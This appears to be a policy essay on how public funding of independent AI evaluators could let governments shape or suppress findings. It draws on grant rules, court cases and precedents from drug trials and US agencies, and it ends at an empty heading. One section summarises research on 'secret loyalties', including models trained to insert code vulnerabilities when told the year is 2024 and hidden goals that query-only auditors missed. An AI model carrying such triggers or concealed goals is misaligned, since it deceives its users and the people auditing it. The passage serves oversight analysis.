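Most of the state laws that Kalkar and colleagues review organise the supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn official IVO status, but developers have no duty to use one. Connecticut will select up to five IVOs for a pilot programme, and Virginia is studying the idea. Illinois, however, requires audits of large frontier developers, which guarantees auditors a small market. If six developers each bought one $1 million audit a year, the $6 million total would employ about 19 specialists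 at $150 an hour. The twice-yearly assessments in the FRONTIER Act would enlarge that market, but the money would still mostly pay for applying existing tests, since a developer gains little from financing a better test that its rivals can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that if demand grows faster than the supply of good auditors, the market may produce large numbers of poor reports.

The government could also create demand as a customer. The same paper recommends that agencies require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. This would help evaluators without the need for a grant programme, but it wouldn't reach developers that don't sell to the government.

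Insurers have reason to want accurate tests because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that insurers of AI agents audit policyholders frequently, repeat performance tests as often as every quarter, and allow time for repairs between two rounds of auditing. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal liability, expects insurers to act as private regulators by refusing to cover unsafe designs. But it notes that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which security measures reduce risk most. AI insurers would have the same difficulty, so they would depend on measurement research that they have little reason to fund and share with competitors.

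Insurance also suits ordinary business losses better than catastrophes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) limits its proposal to well-defined jobs such as translation and compliance review. It says coverage should wait for narrower roles, explicit caps or public management of the risk where insurers lack comparable records of past losses. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise expects insurers to be most useful for risks from deploying AI systems, and less so for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer also need not publish what its auditors find, so its spending may do little for anyone except the policyholder.

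### Would a subsidy displace private money?

A federal grant adds less than its face value to an evaluator's budget if other funders respond by giving less, an effect known as crowding out. For example, an evaluator that receives $5 million a year in donations might win a federal grant of the same size. If its donors then move $3 million elsewhere, its budget grows by only $2 million, and the government now provides 71% of it. That dependence would make it much harder for the evaluator to refuse the government's wishes.

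Americans for Responsible Innovation points to the National Institutes of Health, whose research funding increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. But biotechnology companies can patent and sell what they build on public research, so they have a reason to keep investing. Publicly funded evaluations give AI developers no similar reward. A developer might even cut its own testing if the government paid someone else to do the same work.

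A foundation might treat a federal grant to an evaluator as a sign of quality and give more, or decide that its money would do more good elsewhere. Public money is most likely to displace private spending on tests that developers already run or buy, which include most of the evaluations in their system cards. A subsidy for similar tests would mostly save developers money. Public money would displace much less private spending if it paid for work that nobody now funds.

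### Research or routine audits

Basic measurement research meets that condition best. It includes new testing methods, studies of whether existing tests work, and tools that let outsiders examine a model without exposing confidential information. Any evaluator can use the results, and few clients will pay for them. In 2024, NTIA listed such research as a candidate for federal investment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments, philanthropists and developers fund the technical work that its two highest levels of assurance require.

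Public funders could also reduce waste by asking grantees to share detailed records of each test run. The Hugging Face article describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who all pay for overlapping tests, then report little more than a score. With these records, the next group could spend its money on a new question. Evaluators should still repeat some tests from scratch, since a reused record can't reveal a mistake or deception in the original run.

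Routine audits are a poor use of the same money. They have an identifiable client that can afford them, and they need steady funding, which annual appropriations may not provide. A levy or a compulsory fee would suit them better.

The argument for public money applies in full to independent tests of released models, comparisons between companies and investigations after an accident, because everyone benefits from the published findings and no client wants to pay for them. This is also the work most likely to annoy a funder. A grant for better statistical methods will seldom embarrass an official, but a finding that a favoured company's model is dangerous might, and the evaluator would know that before applying to renew its grant.

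## How a government that pays for research can influence it

A federal agency that funds an evaluator can lawfully affect almost every stage of the work. It writes the call for proposals, picks the winners, sets the terms of the grant and decides whether to renew it. Officials need these powers to spend public money responsibly, but they can also misuse them, and they have a motive to do so when a finding matters to the government.

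### The government's stake in the results

The government is a large customer of the companies that evaluators test. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, cite agreements that the federal purchasing agency signed in August 2025 for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, as well as Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. As a customer, the government has good reason to pay for tests that find a product's flaws. It has less reason to want the results published, since they might embarrass the officials who chose the product or show an adversary how to attack it.

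The Commerce Department, which runs the federal testing office, also promotes American exports. A finding that an American model is easy to misuse could drive away its developer's foreign customers, while the same finding about a Chinese model could help American developers gain some. The department could therefore sincerely support testing and still prefer some results to others.

The administration also has a policy on what models should say. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or memo M-26-04, applies to large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that agencies buy. These models must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Agencies must write these principles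 into new contracts, and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy's *AL 2026-05 Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passes the requirement on to the department's buyers.

M-26-04 does not cover research grants, and it exempts the testing methods and standards that agencies develop for general use. It therefore gives officials no power to tell an evaluator what counts as bias. But it makes any finding about bias more consequential. Agencies judge a model's neutrality from the vendor's documents, which may include the vendor's own bias tests. An independent test that contradicted those documents could put a contract at risk, and officials might welcome or resent the finding depending on the company. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

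### Would the executive test for loyalty to itself?

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman are most concerned about a model with a "secret loyalty", meaning that someone has trained it to advance a particular actor's interests whenever it can. They argue that the executive branch has a strong incentive to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but no incentive to look for loyalty to the executive branch itself.

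Their argument starts from evidence that such training is possible and hard to detect. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. The teams that found it had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data, while a team that could only question the model failed. Most outside evaluators can also only question the models they test.

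The executive branch is also in a position to ask developers for a favour, because it awards their contracts, licenses exports of the chips they need and can bring antitrust cases against them. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of the essay, adds that officials would not have to ask, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate its preferences. FAI proposes giving the testing to the Government Accountability Office or another body that answers to Congress.

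FAI's argument rests on a missing incentive rather than a known case. Its closest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court found that this pressure probably amounted to unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. An incoming administration would also have a strong incentive to look for loyalties to its predecessor, although the predecessor would have had years to benefit from them by then.

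Grants from a federal executive agency to independent evaluators would not fill this gap, because officials who have no incentive to run the test themselves would also have no incentive to pay someone else to run it.

### The rules on federal grants

President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), on 7 August 2025. It covers discretionary grants, which agencies award by choice rather than under a formula set by law, so it would apply to a typical grant programme for evaluators. Senior appointees, most of them political, or their designees must approve each call for proposals and review each award before the agency issues it. They must use their own judgement and may not "routinely defer" to anyone else's recommendation. Where applicable, an award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

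The order also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to add termination-for-convenience clauses to new and existing grants. These clauses let an agency end a grant even if the recipient has done nothing wrong, for example because the agency's priorities have changed. They come from government purchasing, where an agency can cancel an order for goods it no longer needs.

The administration defends the order by arguing that taxpayers have paid for high university overheads, research that other scientists could not reproduce, and projects with political aims that most voters did not share. The last complaint depends on one's politics, but the principle behind it is reasonable, because voters can remove a president whose agencies waste money but cannot remove a panel of professors.

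In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed putting much of the order into binding regulations. Its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) would apply across the government, including the Commerce Department. *FAS Comment RE*, a critical response from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how the rule on termination would change. At present an agency can end a grant if the recipient breaks its terms or makes too little progress, or if Congress cuts the funding. It can also end a grant that no longer serves the programme's goals, but only if the grant's original terms included that ground. Under the proposal, an agency could end any grant that did not serve its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". It would have to give the recipient only a brief summary of its reasons, and the recipient could not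 appeal a termination based on priorities.

The proposal drew almost half a million comments and threats of litigation, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Congress then passed a stopgap funding law, signed on 2 September, that stops the budget office from finalising the rule before 11 December 2026 (dates from NCUIH's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December*, 2026). The block also covers any "substantially similar rule", according to the bill's text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The House passed the law by 370 votes to 48 and the Senate by 90 to 6, according to APPA, a trade association for public power utilities. These margins overstate the opposition to the rule, because voting against the bill also meant voting against keeping the government funded.

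The block on the proposed rule does not suspend the executive order. In November, *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from the biologists' association AIBS, warned that some agencies were writing some of its provisions into their own policies. An evaluator that applied for a federal grant in early December 2026 would face the order's terms immediately and could face the rule's terms before the grant ended.

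### From the call for proposals to the renewal

**Choosing topics.** An agency can avoid an unwelcome finding by not funding the study that might produce it. For example, it might request proposals to test Chinese models and to test what models know about biological weapons, but not to test for political loyalty or for flaws in software the government has just bought. Choosing topics is also the most legitimate form of influence, because somebody has to set priorities for public money and elected officials have a good claim to do it. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether an agency left out a topic because it had other priorities or because it wanted to avoid the results, since there is no suppressed report to find.

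**Selecting grantees.** Under the executive order, if a panel of experts ranks the evaluators that apply for a grant, an appointee can pass over the top applicant and fund the fourth. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities points out in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that an official could cite the president's priorities when the real motive was to punish an applicant for its views. The think tank opposes the proposed rule, but the wording does make this possible, because neither the order nor the proposal requires a test that an applicant could check in advance.

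Some of the order's ordinary-sounding preferences could have the same effect. It favours a broad range of recipients over "a select group of repeat players". That makes sense in a field with thousands of laboratories, but only a handful of organisations can do the most difficult AI evaluations, so the preference would give an official a respectable reason to drop almost any experienced evaluator. The proposed rule would also let agencies consider an applicant's "history of questionable practices", based on public and verifiable information. A developer's published complaint about an evaluator's methods might be enough to start a dispute over whether the evaluator had such a history.

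**Attaching conditions.** An agency can set rules on methods, staff and secrecy, and it can also control when a grantee gets its money. The order tells agencies, where practicable, to make recipients get approval before drawing general grant funds for specific projects and justify each withdrawal in writing. An official could then hold up one awkward project without affecting the rest of the grant. During a grant, the proposed rule would let agencies add conditions based on listed risk factors, but any other new conditions would need the recipient's consent.

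**Delaying or withholding publication.** A grant might give the agency 60 days to check a report for sensitive information, which is reasonable if a test covers weapons. But developers replace their models every few months, so if the agency's lawyers then take a second review period, the published report may describe a model that few people still use. The agency could therefore make a report less useful without ever blocking its publication.

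The proposed rule would also bar recipients from charging publication costs to a grant unless Congress or the agency approved them. This would hurt university researchers, who often pay journals to make their articles free to read. Those who need the money would depend on another agency decision just as their findings were ready. The rule would matter less to METR or Apollo Research, which publish on their own websites.

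**Threatening the money.** An agency can threaten an evaluator's funding before a grant expires. The executive order requires appointees to review awards every year, and termination for convenience lets an agency end an award between reviews. According to Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* (2026), the proposed rule would also let an agency suspend any award for up to 90 days if it considered that to be in its own interest. For an evaluator with a $5 million annual budget that gets 80% of its income from one federal grant, a 90-day suspension would hold back about $1 million. If the evaluator had two months of reserves, it might have to start laying people off before the suspension ended, even if the agency later restored all the money.

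The order directs the budget office to make some exceptions when it adds termination for convenience to the general grant rules, including for the Commerce Department's awards under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories. A company won't build a factory if its funding can disappear halfway through. Specialist evaluators also need stable funding, because they have to hire people for years at a time, but they have no comparable exception.

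**Self-censorship.** An evaluator may change its behaviour even if no official has threatened it. It might leave a sensitive question out of a proposal, choose a milder title for a report, or interpret an ambiguous result more favourably. FAI's point about companies that anticipate a regulator's preferences applies equally to grantees. The Federation of American Scientists cites a related case, the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA and the White House science office from working directly with China without specific authorisation. The trouble of seeking an exception has discouraged beneficial collaboration that the law might have allowed. Those researchers were reacting to a written rule, so the case shows only that people avoid work the rule might permit. An unwritten rule could make them even more cautious, because they have to guess what it forbids.

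### When an evaluator stays silent

A simple model shows why the size of a funder's share matters. Let *B* be an evaluator's annual budget and *s* the share of it that comes from one funder. Let *p* be the added chance of losing that money if the evaluator publishes, and *V* the value it places on publishing, measured as the most money it would give up to do so. The evaluator stays silent when

*s* × *B* × *p* > *V*

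Suppose an evaluator with a $5 million budget would give up $500,000 to publish a finding. It believes publication would raise its chance of losing its federal grant by 25 percentage points.

| | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the funder | $4 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss from publishing | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Decision when *V* is $500,000 | Stays silent | Publishes |
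| Added risk at which it would fall silent | Above 12.5 points | Above 50 points |

The more dependent evaluator gives in to a much weaker threat. The less dependent one would publish unless it thought publishing raised its chance of losing the grant by at least 50 percentage points. Few officials could convey a threat that strong without saying something they would regret if the press reported it.

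The *p* in the model is the evaluator's own estimate, so an agency with a reputation for retaliation can silence evaluators even if it doesn't intend to retaliate. Under the model, minor findings also disappear first. If a result is worth only $100,000 to the evaluator, even the evaluator with a 20% share will drop it once the added risk passes 10 percentage points. Readers would still see occasional dramatic reports and might conclude that nothing was being withheld.

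The legal terms of a grant affect how much money is at risk. The formula includes only one year's budget. If the more dependent evaluator has two years left on a grant that the agency can cancel at will, publishing puts $8 million at risk, and the expected loss doubles to $2 million. If the agency cannot cancel the grant, the evaluator risks only the renewal, a decision that is two years away and that different officials may make.

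The model leaves out several factors. Losing 80% of its budget would probably close an evaluator, while losing 20% would lead to a few job losses, yet the model counts the larger loss as only four times as bad. It therefore understates the danger of dependence. On the other hand, a donor might replace the lost grant because the evaluator had shown courage, and a reputation for candour may bring in other work. Funders may also react together, so an evaluator with five funders could lose three after one controversy.

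An evaluator also has options between publishing a report in full and suppressing it. It can delay the report, soften it or move the worst result to an appendix, all of which are easier than suppressing the report entirely. The formula also omits the government's other forms of leverage, such as security clearances, access to classified information and licences for auditors. The model starts when a finding exists, so it leaves out the studies that an agency never funded and the outspoken evaluators that the agency never selected.

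### What the Constitution allows a funder to demand

The First Amendment restricts what the government can demand in return for money, but officials still have wide discretion within the programme they are funding.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, rules for clinics that received federal family-planning grants. The rules barred the clinics from counselling patients about abortion, or referring them for one, within the funded project. Clinics could do both outside the project if they kept that work physically and financially separate from it. The Court reasoned that the government may pay for one activity and not another, and that the clinics and their staff remained free to speak outside the project.

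*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned grants to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress required recipients to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that this would alienate people they were trying to help and restrict what they could say in work they funded themselves. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. The Court held that the government may set conditions that define what it is paying for, but may not use the money to control speech outside the programme.

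The Office of Management and Budget cites the 2013 case in its proposed grant rule for the principle that a party who dislikes a grant's limits should generally decline the money. The Court did state that principle, but it ruled for the groups that sued, which had not declined the money. In the same passage, the office accepts that an agency may not use funding to regulate speech outside the programme.

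Applied to AI evaluation, the two cases would let an agency pay for cybersecurity tests and forbid grantees to spend the money on tests of political bias. The agency could not require an evaluator to declare American models safe as a condition of funding, or forbid it to criticise federal AI policy in work that donors had paid for. *Rust* protects a grantee's outside speech best when that speech is easy to separate from the funded project, which is difficult for a small evaluator. A clinic can open a second office, but an evaluator with twelve researchers may use the same staff, software and model access for all its work, and splitting them could cost more than the grant is worth.

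The law is less clear on whether an agency could require its approval before an evaluator published results that the agency had paid for. A broad reading of *Rust* supports such a condition, because the reports would be part of the funded programme. But the Court also described universities as a traditional sphere of free expression, where the government has less power to control speech through funding conditions. Later in 1991, a federal trial court relied on that passage to strike down a clause in a contract for artificial heart research at Stanford University. The clause required the government's approval before researchers published preliminary findings. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision, and a nonprofit or company that tests AI models might not get the same protection as a university.

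Officials also cannot legally cancel a grant to punish protected speech, but an evaluator that sued would have to prove their motive. That is hard when the agency can cite a change in priorities and need only summarise its reasons. Litigation is also slow. The groups in the 2013 case first sued in 2005, and few evaluators could wait eight years for their money.

### Does peer review keep public research free?

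Defenders of public funding can reply that governments have paid for science for generations without controlling its results. According to the Federation of American Scientists, since the Second World War expert reviewers have applied published criteria, programme officers have recorded their reasons, and outsiders have been able to trace funding decisions to the technical merit of proposals. Arm's-length agencies, which award public money without daily direction from politicians, added more protection. Researchers on federal grants have regularly published findings about pollution, drugs and public health that were unwelcome to officials.

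This is a strong argument against the view that public money always corrupts research, but it is less reassuring about a new grant programme under the current rules. The executive order keeps peer review but makes it strictly advisory. That formal change is smaller than it looks, because reviewers' advice was not always binding before. But the habit of following that advice protected researchers, and the order tells appointees not to defer to it routinely.

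The order also covers arm's-length agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF). The budget office reports that NSF has already reviewed its existing awards to align them with agency priorities, as far as the law permitted. But after reading thousands of comments, NSF dropped the provisions in its draft guidance that were based only on the proposed rule.

Peer review also has faults. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposes the new political review, concedes that merit review has become slow and risk-averse. In a field as small as AI evaluation, the reviewers would often be the applicants' competitors, former colleagues or friends. A check by someone outside that group could be useful, but an appointee with a stake in the results is a poor choice to provide it.

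A small programme is also easier for political appointees to influence than a large one. NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes roughly 8,300 awards to some 3,000 institutions. No appointee can follow them all, and most would never interest a politician. A $20 million programme for AI evaluators might make fifteen grants, so an appointee could read every proposal. The resulting reports would name the products of companies that the government buys from, regulates and promotes. Independent evaluators would also depend more heavily on their grants, because they usually lack the salary and laboratory that a university scientist may still have after losing federal funding.

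Congress could restore some of the protection by law, because the order applies only as far as existing law permits. For example, a statute could require an agency to follow expert reviewers' rankings when it chooses which evaluators to fund.

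## What other fields show about funders and findings

AI evaluation is too new to have much of a record of how funders treat findings they dislike. Medicine, British policy research and several American agencies have longer records. Those records contain plenty of evidence about companies that pay for research on their own products, but much less about governments. The best evidence on governments is a British survey and a few American cases that people still cite decades later.

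### Drug companies and clinical trials

Clinical trials are a good place to look for a funder's influence because most published reports list their funding sources. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

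Cochrane reports the differences as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 1.27 times as common in industry-sponsored studies as in others. If 60% of the other studies favoured the product, about 76% of the industry-sponsored studies would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
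| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

Industry studies were better than others at blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment, and Cochrane found no difference in how the two kinds of study assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. It concluded that the standard quality checks could not explain the bias. Some of the bias probably comes from interpretation, since the conclusions of industry studies matched their results less often than those of other studies.

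A sponsor can also influence which products a trial compares, and how. Richard Deyo, a back-pain researcher, describes in a set of slides how Lilly and Janssen each sponsored trials comparing Lilly's antipsychotic with Janssen's (Deyo, *Hope or Hype*). All five reports from Lilly's trials favoured Lilly's drug, while three of the four from Janssen's favoured Janssen's. Nine reports are very few, but both companies tested the same two drugs, so the drugs themselves can't explain why the results differed by sponsor. Deyo also cites a Carnegie Mellon study of agreements between universities and companies, in which 35% let the sponsor delete information from publications and 53% let the sponsor delay publication.

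Industry-sponsored studies do not always measure larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The industry-sponsored studies measured smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. The difference in conclusions could be due to chance, but it fits Cochrane's finding that sponsorship affects what researchers say about their data.

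More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for ordinary trials, since researchers tend to cite successes. The mixed-funding figure may be lower because a second funder made the trials more balanced, or because companies preferred to share the cost of trials they were less sure would succeed.

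In all these comparisons, nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so a company that paid only for trials it expected to win would get favourable results without biasing any of them.

The Cochrane review also can't show whether public funders bias research, because it groups all non-industry sponsors together. If governments skewed some of the studies they funded, the skewed results would be part of the review's baseline. Separating out government-funded drug trials would help only a little, because governments seldom have drugs of their own to sell and have a much more direct interest in research on their own policies.

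### British academics under government contract

The LSE GV314 Group (2014), in *Evaluation under contract*, surveyed academics who had evaluated policies for British government departments. The group, made up of staff and undergraduates at the London School of Economics, took most of the names from reports published since 2005. It emailed 357 researchers, and 204 (57%) replied.

Only 31% of respondents agreed that the government was often prepared to commission research that might expose a policy's shortcomings, while 49% disagreed. Once a project was under way, 73% thought they had about the right amount of contact with officials, and 17% thought they had too much.

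Officials were more active when they saw a draft. Of the respondents, 52% said officials had asked for at least one substantial change to the findings, meaning one that would affect their interpretation or the weight given to them. Among the 89 researchers who described their response, 74% reached a compromise, 20% made the changes and 5% refused. The survey also covered whether the finished report supported the policy.

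| What happened | Reports | Share that supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Officials set the research questions | 80 | 50% |
| Officials and researchers set them together | 44 | 57% |
| Researchers set them | 43 | 23% |
| Officials requested no substantial changes to the draft | 80 | 46% |
| Officials requested changes and the researcher compromised | 58 | 52% |
| Officials requested changes and the researcher made them | 13 | 15% |
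| Officials requested changes and the researcher refused | 4 | 50% |

Control over the questions had by far the strongest association with the verdict. Reports were more than twice as likely to support the policy when officials had helped set the questions, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. One researcher said officials had replaced the sample of case studies with one more favorable to the policy. Another said officials had refused to allow a comparison with a realistic control group. A researcher who followed such a plan honestly could still produce a report that favored the policy.

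The figures on draft changes are harder to interpret. Researchers who made every requested change wrote the fewest supportive reports, probably because officials had the most reason to intervene when a draft was critical. A harsh report can become milder and still be critical overall. Several respondents said they changed the wording but not the substance. The survey therefore shows that officials often asked for changes and usually got some, but not how often those changes altered a conclusion.

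The group also combined three signs of pressure: official involvement in setting the questions, too much contact, and requests for changes. Among researchers who reported at least two, 50% wrote supportive reports, compared with 42% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The link between questions and verdicts doesn't prove political interference either. A department might define the questions closely for a programme it understands well and give researchers more freedom with a troubled one. Cox and Barbrook-Johnson (2021), in *How does the commissioning process hinder the uptake*, list tight funding, unhelpful timetables and commissioners' lack of skills alongside political influence as obstacles to good evaluation. Some of the bad designs may have come from haste or inexperience.

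The survey probably understates the problem. Academics want to appear able to resist pressure, as the LSE GV314 Group acknowledges. And because most of the names came from published reports, the sample would have missed many researchers whose work a department had suppressed. The sample also excludes commercial researchers, none of whom replied to the group's early approaches. When the group classified the published reports itself, it rated 52% of those by academics as positive, compared with 58% by private consultants and 62% by government staff, although there were too few reports to establish a difference.

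The group attributes the critical reports that did appear to two protections. Academics damage their careers if they compromise their standards, and many departments have research managers who stand between the researchers and the officials responsible for the policy. Specialist AI evaluators would also have a reputation to protect, but most have no university post to fall back on. Under the current American grant rules, they would also deal more directly with political appointees.

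### The back-pain guideline

In the best-known American cases, Congress cut or redirected money after the research had appeared. Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which treatments work and to write guidelines for doctors. In December 1994, the agency told doctors in its guideline *Acute Low Back Problems in Adults* (Bigos, Bowyer and Braen) that 80% of patients with sciatica, a pain that runs down the leg, eventually recover with or without surgery. A research team working for the agency had also found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the back.

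Both findings threatened surgeons' income. The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* reprints a *Health Affairs* history of the dispute. The society attacked the research, and a back surgeon, Neil Kahanovitz, set up a lobbying group that organised letters to Congress. One of his patients worked for Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican who helped lead the effort to end the agency's funding. According to Deyo, the company Sofamor Danek also sought an injunction to block the guidelines.

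Ginieczki (2010), who was AHCPR's liaison with Congress, describes the budget fight in *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep's Clothing?* He knew the people involved but was not a neutral observer. He writes that the House reduced the agency's budget to $65 million, while Deyo says the House bill gave it nothing. The Senate wanted to give it more. AHCPR's *Appropriation History Table* (1998) shows its funding falling 21%, from $159.4 million in fiscal 1995 to $125.2 million in 1996.

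In response, the agency cut its existing research grants and contracts by a quarter. After Congress settled the budget, the agency planned to restore nearly half of what it had cut from grantees since September 1995 (AHCPR, 1996). In June 1996, a House subcommittee cut another $19 million from the proposed 1997 budget, then restored it the same day after health care organisations defended the agency (AHCPR's *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding*). The final 1997 appropriation was $143.5 million.

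These accounts don't report that anyone altered the agency's findings, and Congress left the back-pain guideline in print. But Congress made similar guidelines less likely. In 1996 the agency's head told the House subcommittee that the agency would stop writing guidelines, one of the main jobs Congress had created it to do.

The surgeons were one cause among several. House Republicans also resented the agency's work on President Clinton's failed health care plan, and official reviews had criticised the effectiveness of its guideline programme. The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR* notes that the agency was on a House Budget Committee list of 140 programmes to eliminate. The agency would probably have faced a cut even without the guideline, though the surgeons' campaign made the cut easier to justify.

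Ginieczki credits the agency's recovery partly to its close work with the legislators who controlled its budget. It answered their requests quickly and adopted their priorities, and its funding roughly doubled as it took on work in patient safety and health information technology. It also lost some of its autonomy. Legislators may reasonably ask for research on a worthwhile subject like patient safety, but an agency that has learned to anticipate its funders' wishes will probably follow them without being punished again.

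### Gun-injury research

In 1996 Congress restricted research funding at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The Dickey Amendment barred the agency from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". Its sponsor, Representative Jay Dickey, accused the CDC of political advocacy in its earlier recommendations on firearms.

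*Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (Schwartz, 2019) explains how Congress also redirected the money. The CDC had reportedly spent $2.6 million on gun violence research the year before. Congress kept that sum in the budget but earmarked it for brain injury research in a report accompanying the law. Such reports generally don't bind an agency, but an agency that ignores one risks angering the committees that fund it.

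The amendment did not ban research, and CDC officials did not read it as a ban. GAO's *Safe Firearm Storage* (2017) reports that officials said they still limited firearm research, because Congress had taken away the amount they had spent on it and they had learned that more cuts were possible. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, became subject to the same restriction in 2012 but kept funding firearm research. Unlike the CDC, it had not lost money over such research in 1996. The two agencies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the threat to its budget deterred the CDC more than the amendment's wording did.

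The effect lasted for decades. CDC funding for gun-injury prevention fell by 94% between 1996 and 2018, according to an analysis of the agency's figures in Everytown for Gun Safety's *Why funding gun violence research matters*. Everytown campaigns for gun control, but medical journal research that GAO cites also found low funding. Gun research received 0.7% as much as research on sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection that killed about as many Americans as guns did. A Harvard researcher told GAO that he discouraged students from specialising in firearms because they couldn't make a living at it.

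Congress partly reversed course in December 2019 by approving $25 million for gun violence research. Democrats had sought twice that amount, according to Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again for the first time* (2020). The CDC and NIH each received $12.5 million, as Good Morning America's *Congress approves unprecedented $25 million gun violence research* reported.

Congress had restored the money but had not protected the jobs of the staff who would spend it, and the Trump administration has since put that recovery at risk. It made the CDC lay off more than 2,400 employees, and the division responsible for violence prevention lost an estimated three-quarters of its staff (University of Michigan, *CDC data is helping combat gun violence*).

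### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for Congress. A 1972 law created it to advise members on the effects of new technologies, under a board drawn from both parties and chambers. It closed on 29 September 1995, according to *The OTA Legacy*, after producing about 750 reports and other documents. Closing it saved Congress $22 million a year and eliminated all 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995).

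The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment seems to have had little to do with any particular finding. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* describes it as part of a Republican plan to cut spending, based on the view that other offices could do much of the work. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Congressional Research Service, records other complaints, including that reports took too long and that some were biased. A general dislike of the office's conclusions may have made it an easier target, but the closure is weak evidence that Congress was punishing research.

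OTA is a better example of how little protection a founding statute gives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Office of Technology Assessment* points out that Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still exists on paper. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget provided nothing. The foundation also suggests having a body that answers to Congress test for secret loyalties. That body would face a similar risk of losing its funding, since a bipartisan board and a place in the legislative branch did not save OTA.

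### What the three cases can show

| | AHCPR | CDC gun research | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Congress acted | 1995–96 | 1996 | 1995 |
| Money | Cut from $159.4 million to $125.2 million | $2.6 million redirected | $22 million a year ended |
| Altered findings | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Punishment for findings | Partly | Largely | Probably not |
| What was lost | The guideline programme and some grants | Most CDC work on gun injuries | The whole office |
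| Legal authority afterwards | Remained | Remained | Remains, without funding |

Congress cut all three despite their basis in law, and it would have the same power over an AI testing office or a grant programme for evaluators. A grant that an official can cancel for convenience has even less protection, because the official doesn't need a vote. A budget cut has to pass both chambers, and AHCPR survived because the Senate would not go as far as the House.

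The cases are very weak evidence of how often governments punish research. People remember them because the stakes were high and the cuts were severe. Agencies that published unwelcome findings and kept their budgets are much harder to find in the record because there was no cut to report. The three decisions also came from the same Congress, whose new Republican majority had promised to shrink the government, so they are closer to one episode than to three independent tests.

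These cases are more useful for showing how punishment works. The CDC lost a small sum and remained legally free to continue, but it still avoided the subject for years. An AI evaluator that lost one grant after criticising a favoured company might also avoid the subject, and so might others that saw it happen. The surgeons' campaign also shows that an industry can use Congress to attack publicly funded research, which would matter to evaluators whose findings could cost developers large sums.

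### Which findings apply to AI evaluation

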